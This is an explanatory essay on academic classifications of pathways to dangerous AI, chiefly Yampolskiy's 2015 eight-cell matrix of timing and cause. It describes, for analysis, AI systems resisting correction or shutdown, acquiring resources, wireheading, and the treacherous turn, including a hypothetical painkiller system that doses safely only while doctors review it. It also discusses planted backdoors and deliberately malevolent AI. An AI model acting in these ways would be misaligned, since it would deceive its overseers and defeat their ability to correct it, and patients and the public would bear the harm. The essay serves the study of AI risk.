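# Academic classifications of pathways to dangerous AI in the mid-2010s

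## AI-risk writing before 2015

Between 2015 and 2018, a handful of researchers tried to classify the ways an artificial intelligence (AI) system could become dangerous. Roman Yampolskiy (2015), in *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI*, sorted them by when the danger arises and what causes it. Alexey Turchin and David Denkenberger (2018), in *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, sorted them by the AI's stage of development and whose choices bring about the catastrophe. The risk analysts Anthony Barrett and Seth Baum mapped the combinations of events that would lead to a catastrophe. All of them studied pathways, the sequences of causes that make a system dangerous, rather than the harm it then does.

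Much of the vocabulary in the mid-2010s classifications, and many of the scenarios they covered, came from a small group of writers who had been discussing AI risk on mailing lists and blogs since about 2000.

### The singularitarian community

The central idea in AI-risk writing before 2015 goes back to 1965, when the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so its successors would leave human intelligence far behind. He called this an "intelligence explosion". Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone (2023), in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, trace the idea from Good to Vernor Vinge, whose 1993 essay spread the word "singularity" and raised the possibility of human extinction. Few academics took up these ideas. The astronomer Martin Rees placed Vinge and the futurist Ray Kurzweil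 "at the very edge (or even beyond) the visionary fringe".

The singularitarians expected greater-than-human AI and treated steering it as a practical task. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded their main organisation, the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, in 2000. Its first aim was to build safe advanced AI. Yudkowsky had come to the subject as an enthusiast, and in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* he recalls once believing that the singularity would be too smart to go wrong. By about 2010 the institute's emphasis had shifted. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, gives its purpose as reducing the risk of catastrophe from an intelligence explosion. The institute later took the name Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

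Most of the debate took place outside journals. In the early 2000s, much of it was on the SL4 mailing list, including a dispute over the Singularity Institute's guidelines that Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, documents in *SIAI critique*. Ben Goertzel, another AI researcher in the dispute, suggested that much of the disagreement was about how quickly the singularity would develop. The economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky debated the question of speed again in 2008 blog posts, which MIRI published as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). From 2009, such exchanges usually took place on the community blog LessWrong. When Yudkowsky (2006) drafted a chapter on AI for an academic volume on global catastrophes, he wrote that there were "no existing major works to cite".

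The subject reached universities in several ways. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, and his book *Superintelligence* (2014) gathered the community's ideas for general readers. Burden and colleagues write that the book received wide press coverage and praise from Bill Gates and Elon Musk, and they think this publicity may have helped increase research funding. Brundage (2015) reviewed it in *Futures*, an academic journal. In 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, made its first research grants with Musk's money. Yampolskiy thanks the institute and Musk for a grant towards his taxonomy. Around the same time, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society for AI researchers, began hosting workshops on AI and ethics at its annual conference.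 The field was still small, and Yampolskiy also thanks Baum, Barrett and Turchin, who devised the other two schemes, for comments on his draft.

### The basic concepts

Good's argument rests on recursive self-improvement, in which an AI improves its own design and each version helps to build the next. Yudkowsky (2008) compares the process to a nuclear chain reaction. If each improvement triggers an average of k further improvements, one initial improvement leads to a total of 1 + k + k² + .... For k below 1, the sum is finite and equals 1/(1 − k). With k at 0.9994, one of Yudkowsky's two figures, the total is about 1,667 and the process dies out. With k at 1.0006, his other figure, the sum grows without limit. The physicists who built the first reactor in Chicago in 1942 crossed the corresponding threshold by adding one more layer to a pile that they had raised slowly, and Yudkowsky concludes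 that steady work can still end in a jump. This may not happen in AI, since Yudkowsky does not measure k for AI research, and k might well fall as the easy improvements run out.

Takeoff is the period in which an AI rises from about human level to far above it. Writers call it hard if it takes days or weeks, and soft if it is slow enough for people and institutions to react. A hard takeoff does not require self-improving software. Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015), in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, list two other triggers, a conceptual breakthrough that lets AI run on far less hardware and the use of fast computers to develop faster ones. They add that anyone could copy a finished system cheaply. They use AGI, or artificial general intelligence, to mean a system at or above human level across a wide variety of domains, including new ones, whereas narrow AI is competent in one domain or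 a few. They also describe a gradual danger, in which people hand over one decision after another to machines until the machines become very hard to replace.

If one system pulled far ahead of all others, it could become what Bostrom calls a singleton, a single agent that makes the highest-level decisions for the whole world. Turchin and Denkenberger treat this as the baseline story in Yudkowsky's and Bostrom's writing, in which AI grows steadily, one system crosses the threshold of self-improvement, and that system outperforms the rest by many orders of magnitude.

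The standard explanation of why an AI system could be dangerous even if nobody gave it a harmful goal comes from Stephen Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), a paper for the first conference on artificial general intelligence. Whatever a system's goal is, the system will not reach it if someone switches the system off or rewrites the goal, and more resources help with almost any task. Omohundro therefore expects advanced systems to protect themselves, resist changes to their goals, acquire resources and improve their own design. He calls these tendencies "drives" and writes that they "will be present unless explicitly counteracted". Bostrom later used the term "instrumental convergence" for this idea, and many authors speak of "convergent instrumental goals".

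Omohundro argued that a system able to modify itself would come to resemble the rational agent of microeconomics, because an agent that violates certain axioms of rational choice leaves openings that others can exploit. In the transcript of a talk on *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2009) extended the claim to almost every sufficiently powerful AI, including all those under discussion at the conference. Burden and colleagues point out that human beings, the most generally intelligent species known, do not obviously choose their behaviour to maximise anything. General intelligence evidently doesn't require this kind of rationality, and it is unclear whether general AI systems would have it.

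Bostrom's paperclip maximizer combines these ideas. A superintelligent system has the task of making as many paperclips as possible. It works out that it could make more by converting the Earth, including its inhabitants, into a paperclip factory, and that overseers who interfered would reduce the output. The example doesn't require malice, but it does assume that high intelligence can go with a trivial goal, a claim Bostrom calls the orthogonality thesis.

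The same reasoning leads to the treacherous turn, the moment when an AI that has behaved well while weak turns against its makers. Suppose a system has a goal that its makers would reject, and it can predict what they would do if they discovered it. Good behaviour serves that goal best while they can still shut the system down, but it loses that reason to behave well once they cannot. Safe and unsafe systems would therefore pass the same early tests, and a record of good conduct would be weak evidence of later behaviour.

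### Lists, taxonomies and causal models

By 2015, writers had described many scenarios for dangerous AI. Ordering them is a separate task, which can be done more or less strictly. A fire brigade reviewing last year's house fires, for example, could just list the causes as a chip pan, a candle, an arsonist and a bolt of lightning. Such a list can be useful and can always grow, but the position of an entry carries no information, and nobody can tell from the list whether something is missing.

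A taxonomy divides cases by a stated principle and must place every case in exactly one class. "Kitchen fires, electrical fires and night fires" fails because a kitchen toaster that shorts and catches fire at midnight belongs to all three classes, while a candle that ignites a bedroom curtain at noon belongs to none. Dividing fires by human intent works better, with classes for fires set on purpose, fires people caused unintentionally, and fires no human act caused. A fire brigade would still need a rule for fires caused by old wiring that a landlord neglected. Adding an "other" class would ensure that every fire has a place, but would provide no information about the fires in that class.

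Barrett and Baum applied a causal model called a fault tree to AI. A fault tree is a diagram of how events combine to produce an unwanted outcome, with the outcome at the top and the earlier events below it, joined by "and" or "or". For example, a death in a house fire may require that something ignites, that the smoke alarm fails and that the sleeper does not wake. A fault tree can also include probabilities. If a house has a 1 in 100 chance of a fire in a given year, and the alarm independently fails 1 time in 10, the chance of a fire with no alarm is 1 in 1,000. Readers can also use the diagram to find remedies, such as a second alarm on its own battery, which would reduce that chance further. According to Turchin and Denkenberger, Barrett and Baum combined the ways an AI can fail with the ways the protective measures can fail.

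### Earlier groupings of failure

*HUMOR: Friendly AI Critical Failure Table* (Yudkowsky, 2003), the earliest of the community's groupings, was a joke sent to the SL4 mailing list in October 2003 as a page for an imaginary role-playing game. "Friendly AI" was Yudkowsky's term for an AI whose actions benefit humanity. The accompanying rules, reposted as *Humor: GURPS Friendly AI*, rate the skill of building one as "Ridiculously Hard". A player who fails badly rolls three ten-sided dice and looks up the total, from 3 to 30, in the table. At 3, the AI takes any spoken request literally and grants it as a wish. At 16, it explodes and injures everyone within thirty metres. At 22, everything works, but the AI suffered throughout its training, and the simulated people in its imagination died whenever it stopped thinking of them.

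The table lists its 28 entries by dice roll, so adjacent entries are unrelated. A player who rolls 30 must roll twice more, so two failures can occur together. Turchin and Denkenberger nevertheless count the table, which they call "humorous but frightening", among the forerunners of their classification.

Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter comes closer to a principle of classification by dividing failures into philosophical and technical ones. In a philosophical failure, the builders choose the wrong target, so the system would do harm even if it worked. His example is an AI programmed to implement communism by people who sincerely believe communism will make everyone happy. Because they specified a means instead of an end, the AI could not drop the policy on learning that it makes people miserable. In a technical failure, the code does not do what its programmers think it does.

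Yudkowsky illustrates technical failure with a story, which he admits may be apocryphal, about an army project to detect camouflaged tanks. The researchers took 200 photographs, half of them with tanks, and trained a neural network on 100. It classified the other 100 correctly, but did no better than chance in the Pentagon's own tests. The tank photographs had been taken on cloudy days and the others on sunny days, so the network had learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones. Yudkowsky worried that a powerful AI might pass every test during development and fail in the same way once its circumstances changed.

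Yudkowsky's example was a proposal by Hibbard to train machines to recognise human happiness and then use that recognition as their motive. Yudkowsky thought that such a machine might fill the galaxy with tiny smiling faces. In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) objected that Yudkowsky had confused reinforcement learning, a general framework that separates a system's motives from its means, with one kind of neural network. Hibbard may be right about his own proposal, which he had in any case revised by 2004. Yudkowsky's distinction still holds, because systems that use other algorithms can also behave differently in untested conditions than in tested ones.

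The philosopher Colin Allen made a different complaint in a commentary printed with the chapter's reprint, Yudkowsky (2012), *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*. He compared the two warnings to a stockbroker's advice to "buy low, sell high", which is hard to fault but of no practical help. The pair also has weaknesses as a taxonomy. Yudkowsky himself blames the communist example on a lack of technical knowledge, so the two classes are not sharply separated. Both classes also concern builders who mean well, so neither obviously covers an AI that works exactly as a criminal intended.

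Bostrom's 2014 grouping covers what he calls malignant failure modes, in which a project to develop superintelligence ends in existential catastrophe. The EA Forum's *Malignant AI failure mode* defines them briefly. Perverse instantiation is when an AI satisfies its goal in a way its programmers never intended. Infrastructure profusion is when it turns large parts of the accessible universe into equipment for some goal, at the cost of humanity's future. Mind crime is the mistreatment of computational processes that matter morally, a possibility that had already appeared as a dark joke in entry 22 of the 2003 table.

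These modes overlap. If the paperclip task is changed to "make one million, then shut down", the system may still convert the planet into a counting machine, because it can never be quite certain that it has counted correctly. Burden and colleagues discuss this case under perverse instantiation, but it fits the above definition of infrastructure profusion equally well. The modes describe what the AI ends up doing, while the pathway schemes addressed how it came to have such a goal, whether through a bug, a careless specification or sabotage.

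### A survey of remedies

The most academic classification before 2015 covered solutions to AI risk. Kaj Sotala, then at MIRI, and Yampolskiy first released their survey, *Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk*, as a MIRI report. According to its LessWrong announcement, the survey had more than 250 references, and a great many of the site's readers had commented on drafts. *Physica Scripta* published it in December 2014, but Bostrom's book had come out too late for the survey to take proper account of it.

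Sotala and Yampolskiy divide the proposals by where the safeguard is applied. Societal proposals act on the people and institutions around AI, for instance through regulation. External constraints limit what a finished system can do, for instance by confining it. Internal design aims to make the system itself safe, for instance by having it learn human values. For the medium term, they favour regulation, confinement and a few other measures, including AIs that only answer questions. For the long term, they think value learning and human-like architectures are the most promising.

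The survey briefly describes how an AGI might become dangerous, relying on Omohundro and Yudkowsky, but does not classify the ways this could happen. It acknowledges at the start that owners could use AGI for weapons or political takeovers, but concentrates on systems that behave harmfully despite their owners' benign intentions. A remedy also does not identify a cause, since confinement might hold back a system that was badly specified, one that a saboteur had altered or one that had rewritten itself. Yampolskiy's paper of the following year refers readers to the survey for solutions and describes itself as "essentially a classified list" of the ways an AI system could become a problem, which now include deliberate harm.

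## Yampolskiy's matrix of timing and cause

Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, asks how an AI system becomes dangerous, which he thinks people need to know before they can handle such a system properly. He classifies the routes in a table with eight cells, labelled a to h, and gives examples for each. He thinks the usual route in science fiction, in which robots become self-aware and rebel, is probably the least likely.

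### Publication and the claim to be first

Yampolskiy posted the paper on arXiv, a preprint server, in November 2015. In February 2016 it appeared in the proceedings of an AAAI workshop on AI, ethics and society in Phoenix, Arizona, where it fills six pages. Judging by the titles listed in AAAI's *AI, Ethics, and Society*, many of the other workshop papers were about values and motives. One, for example, was about using stories to teach human values to artificial agents, and another was about formalising convergent instrumental goals. A Future of Life Institute grant for evaluating safe ways to develop superintelligence paid for part of Yampolskiy's work.

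Yampolskiy writes that, to the best of his knowledge, his is the first attempt to classify systematically the pathways to malevolent AI. He mentions earlier work by Özkural, who had surveyed goals and general rules that might lead an AI to behave malevolently, and by Turchin, who had listed undesirable behaviours at different stages of an AI's development. He also borrows several examples from Turchin's online posts. Neither Özkural nor Turchin had sorted systems by what made them dangerous, so Yampolskiy's claim is plausible if "pathway" means a sequence of causes. Sotala uses the word differently in *From Mostly Harmless to Civilization-Threatening*, subtitled "Pathways to Dangerous Artificial Intelligences". That paper outlines routes by which an AI might reach superintelligence, in order to estimate how much people should worry about it.

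The text changed little between the arXiv preprint and the workshop paper, a copy of which is in the University of Louisville's repository. Both have the same matrix and examples, and in both Yampolskiy remarks that very little can be done to prevent malevolent AI until making it is a crime. In the Louisville copy, he also thanks Barrett and Turchin and adds one substantive sentence near the end, saying that researchers therefore need a way to tell a malevolent AI from a slightly more effective military weapon. This is a difficulty for his scheme because he counts military robots among the systems that people make dangerous on purpose.

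Carlson (2019), in *Safe Artificial General Intelligence via Distributed Ledger Technology*, reports that Yampolskiy concludes by calling a formal proof of a taxonomy's completeness important. Neither the arXiv version nor the Louisville copy contains that remark or offers a proof. The remark may come from the printed proceedings, whose wording seems to differ slightly, since the abstract in the university's catalogue entry, Yampolskiy (2016), *Taxonomy of pathways to dangerous artificial intelligence*, cites Turchin's posts in a form that appears in neither of the other texts. Carlson's reference does not settle the source, because it gives the workshop together with a link to arXiv.

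### Two rows and four columns

The matrix has one row for each of two stages and one column for each of four kinds of cause.

| | External cause: on purpose | External cause: by mistake | External cause: environment | Internal cause: independently |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Pre-deployment** | a | c | e | g |
| **Post-deployment** | b | d | f | h |

The rows show whether a system acquires its undesirable properties before or after someone puts it to its intended use. The columns separate external causes from internal ones, by which Yampolskiy means changes that the system makes to itself. He subdivides only the external causes, into deliberate actions, side effects of poor design, and miscellaneous cases involving the system's surroundings.

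The matrix has eight cells, formed by two rows for timing and four columns for cause. People often mistakenly summarise it as three separate axes: before or after deployment, external or internal, and deliberate or accidental. Those axes also give eight combinations, but they group cases differently. They would separate a system that chose to do harm from one that harmed people by accident, whereas the matrix puts both in the "independently" column. They would also group a cosmic ray with a programming error as external accidents, whereas the matrix keeps them apart. Yampolskiy's (2023) lecture slides, *Future of AI, Safety & Security*, summarise the scheme as four causes with two letters each and omit the timing.

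### The examples in each cell

Cell a covers systems that people deliberately make dangerous before deployment. Some are harmful by design, such as computer viruses, spyware, cyber weapons, military drones and robot soldiers. In 2015 a person still had to approve a military robot's decision to kill, but Yampolskiy argues that armed forces could drop this requirement at any time because there was no technical obstacle. Other systems start out harmless and are sabotaged during development. A programmer, a tester or even a janitor with access could alter the software, hackers could break into an unfinished project, and someone could deliberately supply unsafe training data. Yampolskiy also includes software that commits crimes while shielding its maker from legal responsibility, and cites a news story about a bot that had bought drugs and a fake passport. He regards AI that people make dangerous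 on purpose as the worst kind.

In cell b, someone corrupts a safe system after its release. The simplest ways are to lie to it or to order it to do something illegal. Yampolskiy expects companies to sell general-purpose AI that needs only goals from the buyer, which would make such orders much easier to give. Hackers could also change the system itself. In his example, they alter the fitness function, the formula the system uses to score its options. Suppose a medical system chooses the policy x with the highest value of f(x) = −N(x), where N(x) is the number of cancer cases that would result, so it picks the policy with the fewest cases. If a hacker deletes the minus sign, the same search picks the policy with the most cases, and a better search would find a more harmful policy.

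The remaining examples in cell b are more speculative. An AI might catch a computer virus, or a "cognitive" virus resembling the ideas that cults spread among people. If it cared about its own survival or someone else's, a criminal could blackmail it by threatening either. Hackers or campaigners for machine rights might free an unsafe AI from the laboratory where its makers were testing it.

Cell c covers design mistakes, which Yampolskiy thinks are the most discussed source of danger. They include bugs, badly chosen weights in the fitness function and goals that conflict with human values. A design team might also base an AI on a computer copy of an unvetted person's brain, giving greed and envy far more power than they have in one human being. Teaching a machine to respond emotionally might make its decisions less rational. The last mistake he lists is failing to make the system accept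 correction. Such a system may resist repair or shutdown if its designers later discover another error.

Cell d contains mistakes that are discovered or made while a system is in use. Yampolskiy illustrates misheard commands with two phrases that sound nearly alike, "recognize speech using common sense" and "wreck a nice beach you sing calm incense". A system that read its user's thoughts, to save the trouble of typing, might carry out subconscious wishes or nightmares. A user might give a foolish order. An artificial lawyer might find a dangerous loophole, and an AI whose task was to protect humanity might act like an overly strict parent and leave people no freedom. Even a system built only to answer questions might try to obtain more computing power, whatever the consequences. Yampolskiy also puts two of the drives Omohundro predicted, self-preservation and acquiring resources, in this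 cell.

The environment column has the fewest and strangest examples. Cell e covers AI that arrives complete from an unknown source. Astronomers in the search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI) might pick up a signal containing a program, which might not be friendly to humans. Yampolskiy also mentions a systematic or random search through the space of possible minds, a computer copy of an animal's brain, and the possibility of someday running inactive stretches of DNA as computer code.

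Cell f concerns physical accidents to a system in use. Manufacturing defects and cosmic rays occasionally flip a bit, changing a stored 0 to a 1 or the reverse. If a single bit recorded whether a system was to be friendly, one flip would make it unfriendly. Yampolskiy calls this highly unlikely but thinks designers should allow for it because the probability is not zero. A flip could have the same effect as hacking the fitness function in cell b, since a number's sign is often stored as one bit. An investigator examining only the damaged memory might be unable to tell the two apart. The defenses differ, though, since passwords and access controls would help against a hacker and error-correcting memory would help against a cosmic ray.

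Cells g and h contain systems that change themselves. In cell g, developers grow a superintelligent AI from a "seed" through recursive self-improvement. Yampolskiy considers this one of the most likely ways to create superintelligent AI. As it improves, the system might become self-aware, independent or emotional, and less likely to follow its built-in rules. Its growing need for resources might also harm life on Earth.

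Cell h has the most examples of the eight for its length. Yampolskiy includes wireheading, in which a system tampers with its own measure of success instead of doing its task, and an AI with emotions that steals from the rich to give to the poor. A system might also check its beliefs against the world and discard its friendliness as a bias. Several AIs might be safe on their own but dangerous together, or the parts of one AI might conflict over different sub-goals. The cell also contains the treacherous turn and a real case involving IBM's question-answering system Watson, which learned to swear from the Urban Dictionary, a website of slang. Its developers had to add a filter.

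### One medical system in eight cells

Suppose a group of hospitals uses an AI system to set doses of a strong painkiller, and patients begin to die of overdoses. The same harm could fall in any of the matrix's eight cells, depending on when and why the system became dangerous.

| Cell | How the system comes to prescribe overdoses |
|---|---|
| a | During development, a programmer with a grudge adds a hidden rule that triples the dose at one hospital. |
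| b | After installation, a hacker flips the sign of the penalty for side effects, and the system starts to seek them. |
| c | The developers reward the system for reducing pain and give too little weight to the risk that patients stop breathing. |
| d | A doctor dictates "fifteen milligrams" and the system records "fifty". |
| e | The hospitals adopt a finished program of unknown origin, which nobody there designed or understands. |
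| f | A cosmic ray flips a bit in the memory that holds the maximum dose. |
| g | In the laboratory, the system rewrites its own code to run faster and removes a safety check. |
| h | In use, the system goes on changing itself until low pain scores are its only goal. It prescribes cautiously while doctors review every dose, and raises the doses once they stop. |

The cosmic ray needs to flip only one bit. A computer might store a maximum dose of 20 milligrams as the binary number 00010100 (16 + 4). If the bit worth 64 flips from 0 to 1, the number becomes 01010100, or 84, and the system will accept a dose more than four times the intended limit.

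The hospitals would need to know which of these histories had occurred, because a fix for one might not work for another. Retraining the system with a heavier penalty for breathing problems would help with the design mistake in cell c, but a hacker could still flip the sign again. Reading each dose back to the doctor would catch the misheard order but not the hidden rule. If the system behaved well only under review, a second round of tests might find nothing wrong. This is the strongest case for classifying pathways, and the matrix is a good reminder to consider explanations that might not come to mind first.

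Some placements depend on details that the hospitals might never learn. Somebody must have written the program of unknown origin in cell e. If the author was a criminal who planted it, the case would move to cell a, and if the author was merely careless, it would move to cell c. The hospitals put it under "environment" only because they do not know its history. An investigator might also reasonably blame the misheard order on the system's design and choose cell c, because a designer could have made the system ask for confirmation.

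### Two principles in one set of columns

These difficulties arise because the columns combine the question of who or what caused the danger with the question of whether the cause was deliberate. The headings "on purpose" and "by mistake" concern people's intentions, while "environment" and "independently" concern where the change came from.

Separating the source of a danger from whether it was intended gives two classes for people, deliberate and mistaken, and the same two for AI systems, at least if they are capable of intentions. The physical surroundings have no intentions, so they need only one class. These five kinds of cause, across two stages, make ten cells instead of eight. *Error-Correction for AI Safety* (Aliman, Elands and colleagues, 2020), which Yampolskiy co-authored, splits the internal column in this way.

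The lack of a division by intent matters most in cell h, which includes both a system that conceals its aims for years and a system that picks up swear words. These call for entirely different responses. Watson's developers could see the problem and filter the output, but good output from a system that is hiding its aims doesn't show that the system is safe. In the human columns, Yampolskiy separates saboteurs from careless programmers. He may have treated machines differently because it was far from clear in 2015 that any AI system had intentions. But his description of the treacherous turn, in which an AI pretends to be benign, already assumes something very like an intention.

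Watson's place in the internal column is also doubtful. Yampolskiy attributes the swearing to learning from bad data, and people chose the data. The classification depends on whether learning counts as a change that the system makes to itself, and the paper contains no rule for deciding this. If learning does count, most failures of machine learning are internal, because training adjusts the numbers that determine how a system behaves. The neural network in Yudkowsky's tank story, which learned to recognise cloudy days, would then move into the internal column along with nearly every other trained system. If learning does not count, Watson was an external mistake and should be in cell c or d.

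Yampolskiy's "by mistake" column includes systems that work as their makers intended. He imagines an AI that the Islamic State builds to enforce Sharia law. Many people in the West would call it malevolent, he writes, just as the Islamic State would call an AI malevolent if it enforced liberal democracy. He puts both in cell c, but by the column headings they belong in cell a, because each team got the system it wanted. The placement makes sense only if "on purpose" means that the makers themselves regard the result as harmful, and few people who build weapons or enforce laws see their work that way.

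The "environment" category is no better defined. The matrix classes copying an unvetted person's brain into a computer as a design mistake (cell c) but copying an animal's brain as an environmental cause (cell e), although in both cases people decide to make the copy and fail to foresee the result. If aliens sent a hostile program in a SETI signal, hoping somebody would run it, the danger would be deliberate from the start and would count as environmental only because the senders are not human.

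The matrix does not clearly cover every pathway to dangerous AI. It has a place for every external cause, because any that is neither deliberate nor a mistake can go under "environment", which Yampolskiy describes as miscellaneous. But the internal column is only for changes that the system makes to itself. In his conclusion, Yampolskiy warns that even a benign and properly designed system may be a significant risk, simply because it is very intelligent, very complex and faster than people can react. None of the eight cells clearly covers this case, since nobody meant harm or made a mistake, the environment did not cause the danger and the system did not modify itself. His groups of AIs that are safe individually but dangerous together also have no clear place. He lists them under self-modification in cell h, although no member of the group has to change.

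### What "before deployment" means

The rows, like the columns, mix two distinctions, though they look simpler. Yampolskiy introduces them as the stages at which a system can acquire undesirable properties. By that rule, a programming error belongs in the upper row even if nobody notices it for ten years. Yet the first examples in cell d, in the lower row, are bugs and design mistakes that a system "may still contain" after deployment. He seems to have sorted these by when the harm appears rather than by when the flaw entered the system.

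The difference would affect any count of cases. If timing means when the fault arose, most bugs are pre-deployment and better testing is the obvious remedy. If it means when harm first occurred, almost every case that reaches the public is post-deployment. The hospital example could go in either row, because the developers neglected breathing problems in the laboratory but the first patient died on a ward.

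One example fits neither reading. In cell b, activists release an AI from a laboratory whose staff never intended to deploy it. The AI was already unsafe before its release, and it was never deployed in the ordinary sense. Yampolskiy seems to treat an escape as a sort of deployment, which is sensible enough from the public's point of view but stretches the definition.

Yampolskiy himself drops the division between the two stages for self-improving systems. He writes that the difference is "very blurry" in cells g and h, and that it might be better to ask whether the system has already exceeded human intelligence. He then describes cell h as covering dangers from superhuman AI. This adjustment is reasonable, because a system that keeps rewriting itself has no finished version to deploy. But it means that the bottom row stands for release in the first three columns and for superhuman ability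 in the fourth. Watson was nowhere near superhuman, so by this definition it does not belong in cell h.

### Overlap between the cells

Yampolskiy acknowledges that a system may pick up problems at both stages. He also says that most of the problems he reports could go in several categories, and that he put each one where it was most likely to occur. The matrix is therefore not a strict taxonomy. Others would find his placement rule hard to apply because he does not give the estimates of likelihood it relies on.

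One practical test of a classification is whether people who use it separately put the same case in the same class. Yampolskiy's paper reports no such test of the matrix, but his later work suggests how one might turn out. In 2015 he put systems that resist correction in cell c, as a design mistake, but the table of examples by Aliman and colleagues lists non-corrigible systems as operational failures, in cell d. The drive to acquire resources moved the other way, from cell d in 2015 to cell c in the 2020 paper, which puts convergent instrumental goals there on the grounds that the developers must have given the system the reasoning abilities that lead to them. Watson's swearing, which came from bad data, was in cell h, but Yampolskiy's lecture slides list bad data among engineering mistakes, under c and d.

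There are reasonable arguments for and against each of these changes. If the scheme's inventor and his colleagues sort the same examples differently from one paper to the next, other people are unlikely to agree either, and a count of the failures in each cell would partly depend on who did the counting.

Overlap between categories matters less if the purpose is to find safeguards. Carlson took entries from the lists by Yampolskiy and Turchin one at a time and asked which of eleven proposed safeguards, most of them based on blockchains, would help with each. Only one, secure proof of identity, would help against a saboteur who impersonates a member of staff, while nine would help against sabotage by someone with legitimate access. Carlson found no guaranteed solution for people who lose their work and their motivation to machines. Carlson welcomes the overlap because a danger listed under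 two headings has two chances of being noticed. The exercise cannot show that the lists are complete, and it does not establish that the safeguards would work. Still, the matrix is probably more useful for this kind of review. A safety team can ask what could go wrong in each of the eight cells, and it loses nothing if the same problem comes up twice.

### Probability, severity and combinations

The matrix does not show which of its eight cells deserve the most attention. In the text, Yampolskiy makes a few remarks about likelihood, such as that bit flips are very rare and that people will most likely design or evolve advanced AI rather than receive it from space. He gives no numbers, and some of the remarks seem to conflict. He calls a self-aware robot that rebels probably the least likely path to dangerous AI, but in cell g he describes a system that becomes self-aware and pursues its own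 goals during what he considers one of the most likely ways to build superintelligence. The two statements are compatible if self-improving systems seldom turn out like that, but he does not estimate how often they would.

The matrix also leaves out severity. Cell h includes both Watson's swearing, which was a nuisance, and a successful takeover by a superhuman AI, which could end humanity. Separately from the matrix, Yampolskiy writes that AI systems lie on a spectrum from completely benign to completely evil, with most somewhere in the middle. He names technological unemployment as a mild danger but does not assign it to a cell. It would be hard to place, since machines usually put people out of work by doing what their makers intended.

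His definition of danger also excludes little. He begins with Bostrom's term "artificial intelligence hazard", a threat that comes mainly from the sophistication of a program's thinking rather than from the equipment it initially controls. Many of his examples fit this definition poorly. A military robot is dangerous largely because it carries weapons, and a very simple program can kill someone if it misinterprets a spoken command. Yampolskiy also uses "dangerous", "malicious" and "malevolent" interchangeably, although an AI that malfunctions because of a cosmic ray is not malicious. As a result, today's software faults appear alongside speculation about superintelligence. This breadth is useful for a checklist, but it makes it nearly impossible to generalize about the contents of a cell.

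The matrix's most serious omission is how causes combine. In the hospital example, a misheard dose might be harmless if the system enforced a sensible maximum, and a corrupted maximum might be harmless if every order was correct. A patient dies when both faults occur together. Eight cells give 28 possible pairs of causes, and the matrix has no place for any of them. An investigator could tick both d and f, but the ticks would not show whether either fault alone was enough to kill the patient or whether it took both.

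The difference can be large. Suppose each fault has a 1 in 100 chance of affecting a given prescription, independently of the other. If either is enough to cause an overdose, the probability is 1 − 0.99², or about 2 in 100. If both are necessary, it is 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000, about 200 times smaller. To tell these situations apart, an analyst needs a diagram of how the events connect, such as Barrett and Baum's (2017) graphical model of pathways to superintelligence catastrophe.

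## The argument that deliberately harmful AI is the worst case

Yampolskiy does not think the eight cells of the matrix are equally important, although the matrix does not rank them. Most AI safety work in 2015 concerned poor design, but he says his paper's "main argument" is that the most important problem is AI that people design to be malevolent. He quotes the philosopher John Searle, who found it easy to imagine someone programming robots to kill every human they recognise, which would not require the robots to have wishes of their own.

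### Premises and conclusion

Yampolskiy gives his reasons in a few sentences, some under cell a and some in his conclusion. The argument runs roughly as follows.

1. Any defect that could make an AI system dangerous by accident, such as a harmful goal or resistance to being switched off, is one that a designer could build in on purpose.
2. A designer who means harm can combine several of these defects in one system.
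3. So the most dangerous kind of AI is one that people make malevolent on purpose.
4. Its designer would also try to defeat other people's safeguards, so it is the hardest kind to defend against.
5. Deliberate malevolent design is therefore the most important problem in AI safety.

In 2015 Yampolskiy inferred the difficulty of defence directly from the fact that a designer can include every defect. The reason in step 4 comes from a later paper, *Unethical Research* (2016), in which Pistono and Yampolskiy expect that people who build a malevolent AI would equip it to resist any safety researcher who tried to repair it.

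The premises don't quite show that deliberately harmful AI is the most dangerous kind. If a designer can reproduce any accident, the worst deliberate AI is at least as bad as the worst accidental one, but the two may be equally bad. Pistono and Yampolskiy list what a malevolent superintelligence might attempt, from seizing resources to destroying the planet, and describe human extinction as arguably the worst outcome for humans because nobody could undo it. Bostrom's paperclip maximizer would cause extinction without malice. The best reply is that malice could lead to something worse than extinction, such as endless torture, which an accident is unlikely to produce. Pistono and Yampolskiy mention torture but rank it below extinction.

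Designers can also include only the defects they can think of and know how to produce. Yampolskiy words the point differently in *Fighting malevolent AI*, a popular article in The Conversation about his research, writing that deliberately dangerous AI is "just as likely to include all other types of safety problems". This is a better premise because people who build weapons also make programming errors, so their system could have accidental faults on top of the intended ones.

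It is less clear that deliberate harm is the hardest to defend against. The police can arrest a saboteur, and the threat of prison may deter others, but neither measure prevents bugs. Yampolskiy, however, expects that little could be done once AI is widespread. Others had proposed a benevolent singleton that would stop anyone from building malevolent systems, but he thinks this would very likely fail, because a malevolent system might come first or the singleton might not be capable enough.

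An AI that acquired a harmful goal by accident could plan around safeguards just as a human enemy could, as in the treacherous turn. In Yampolskiy's defence, human attackers already exist, whereas an AI able to outwit its makers for years is still hypothetical.

### The answer to sceptics

Yampolskiy thinks the possibility of deliberately harmful AI also defeats a common criticism of AI safety research. Some critics, whom he calls "AI risk deniers", say that the supposed dangers are side effects of particular implementations and may never appear in real systems. He replies that this criticism does not apply to systems that are dangerous by design. He is right about critics who simply expect engineers to avoid mistakes, since good engineering would make a malicious system more effective.

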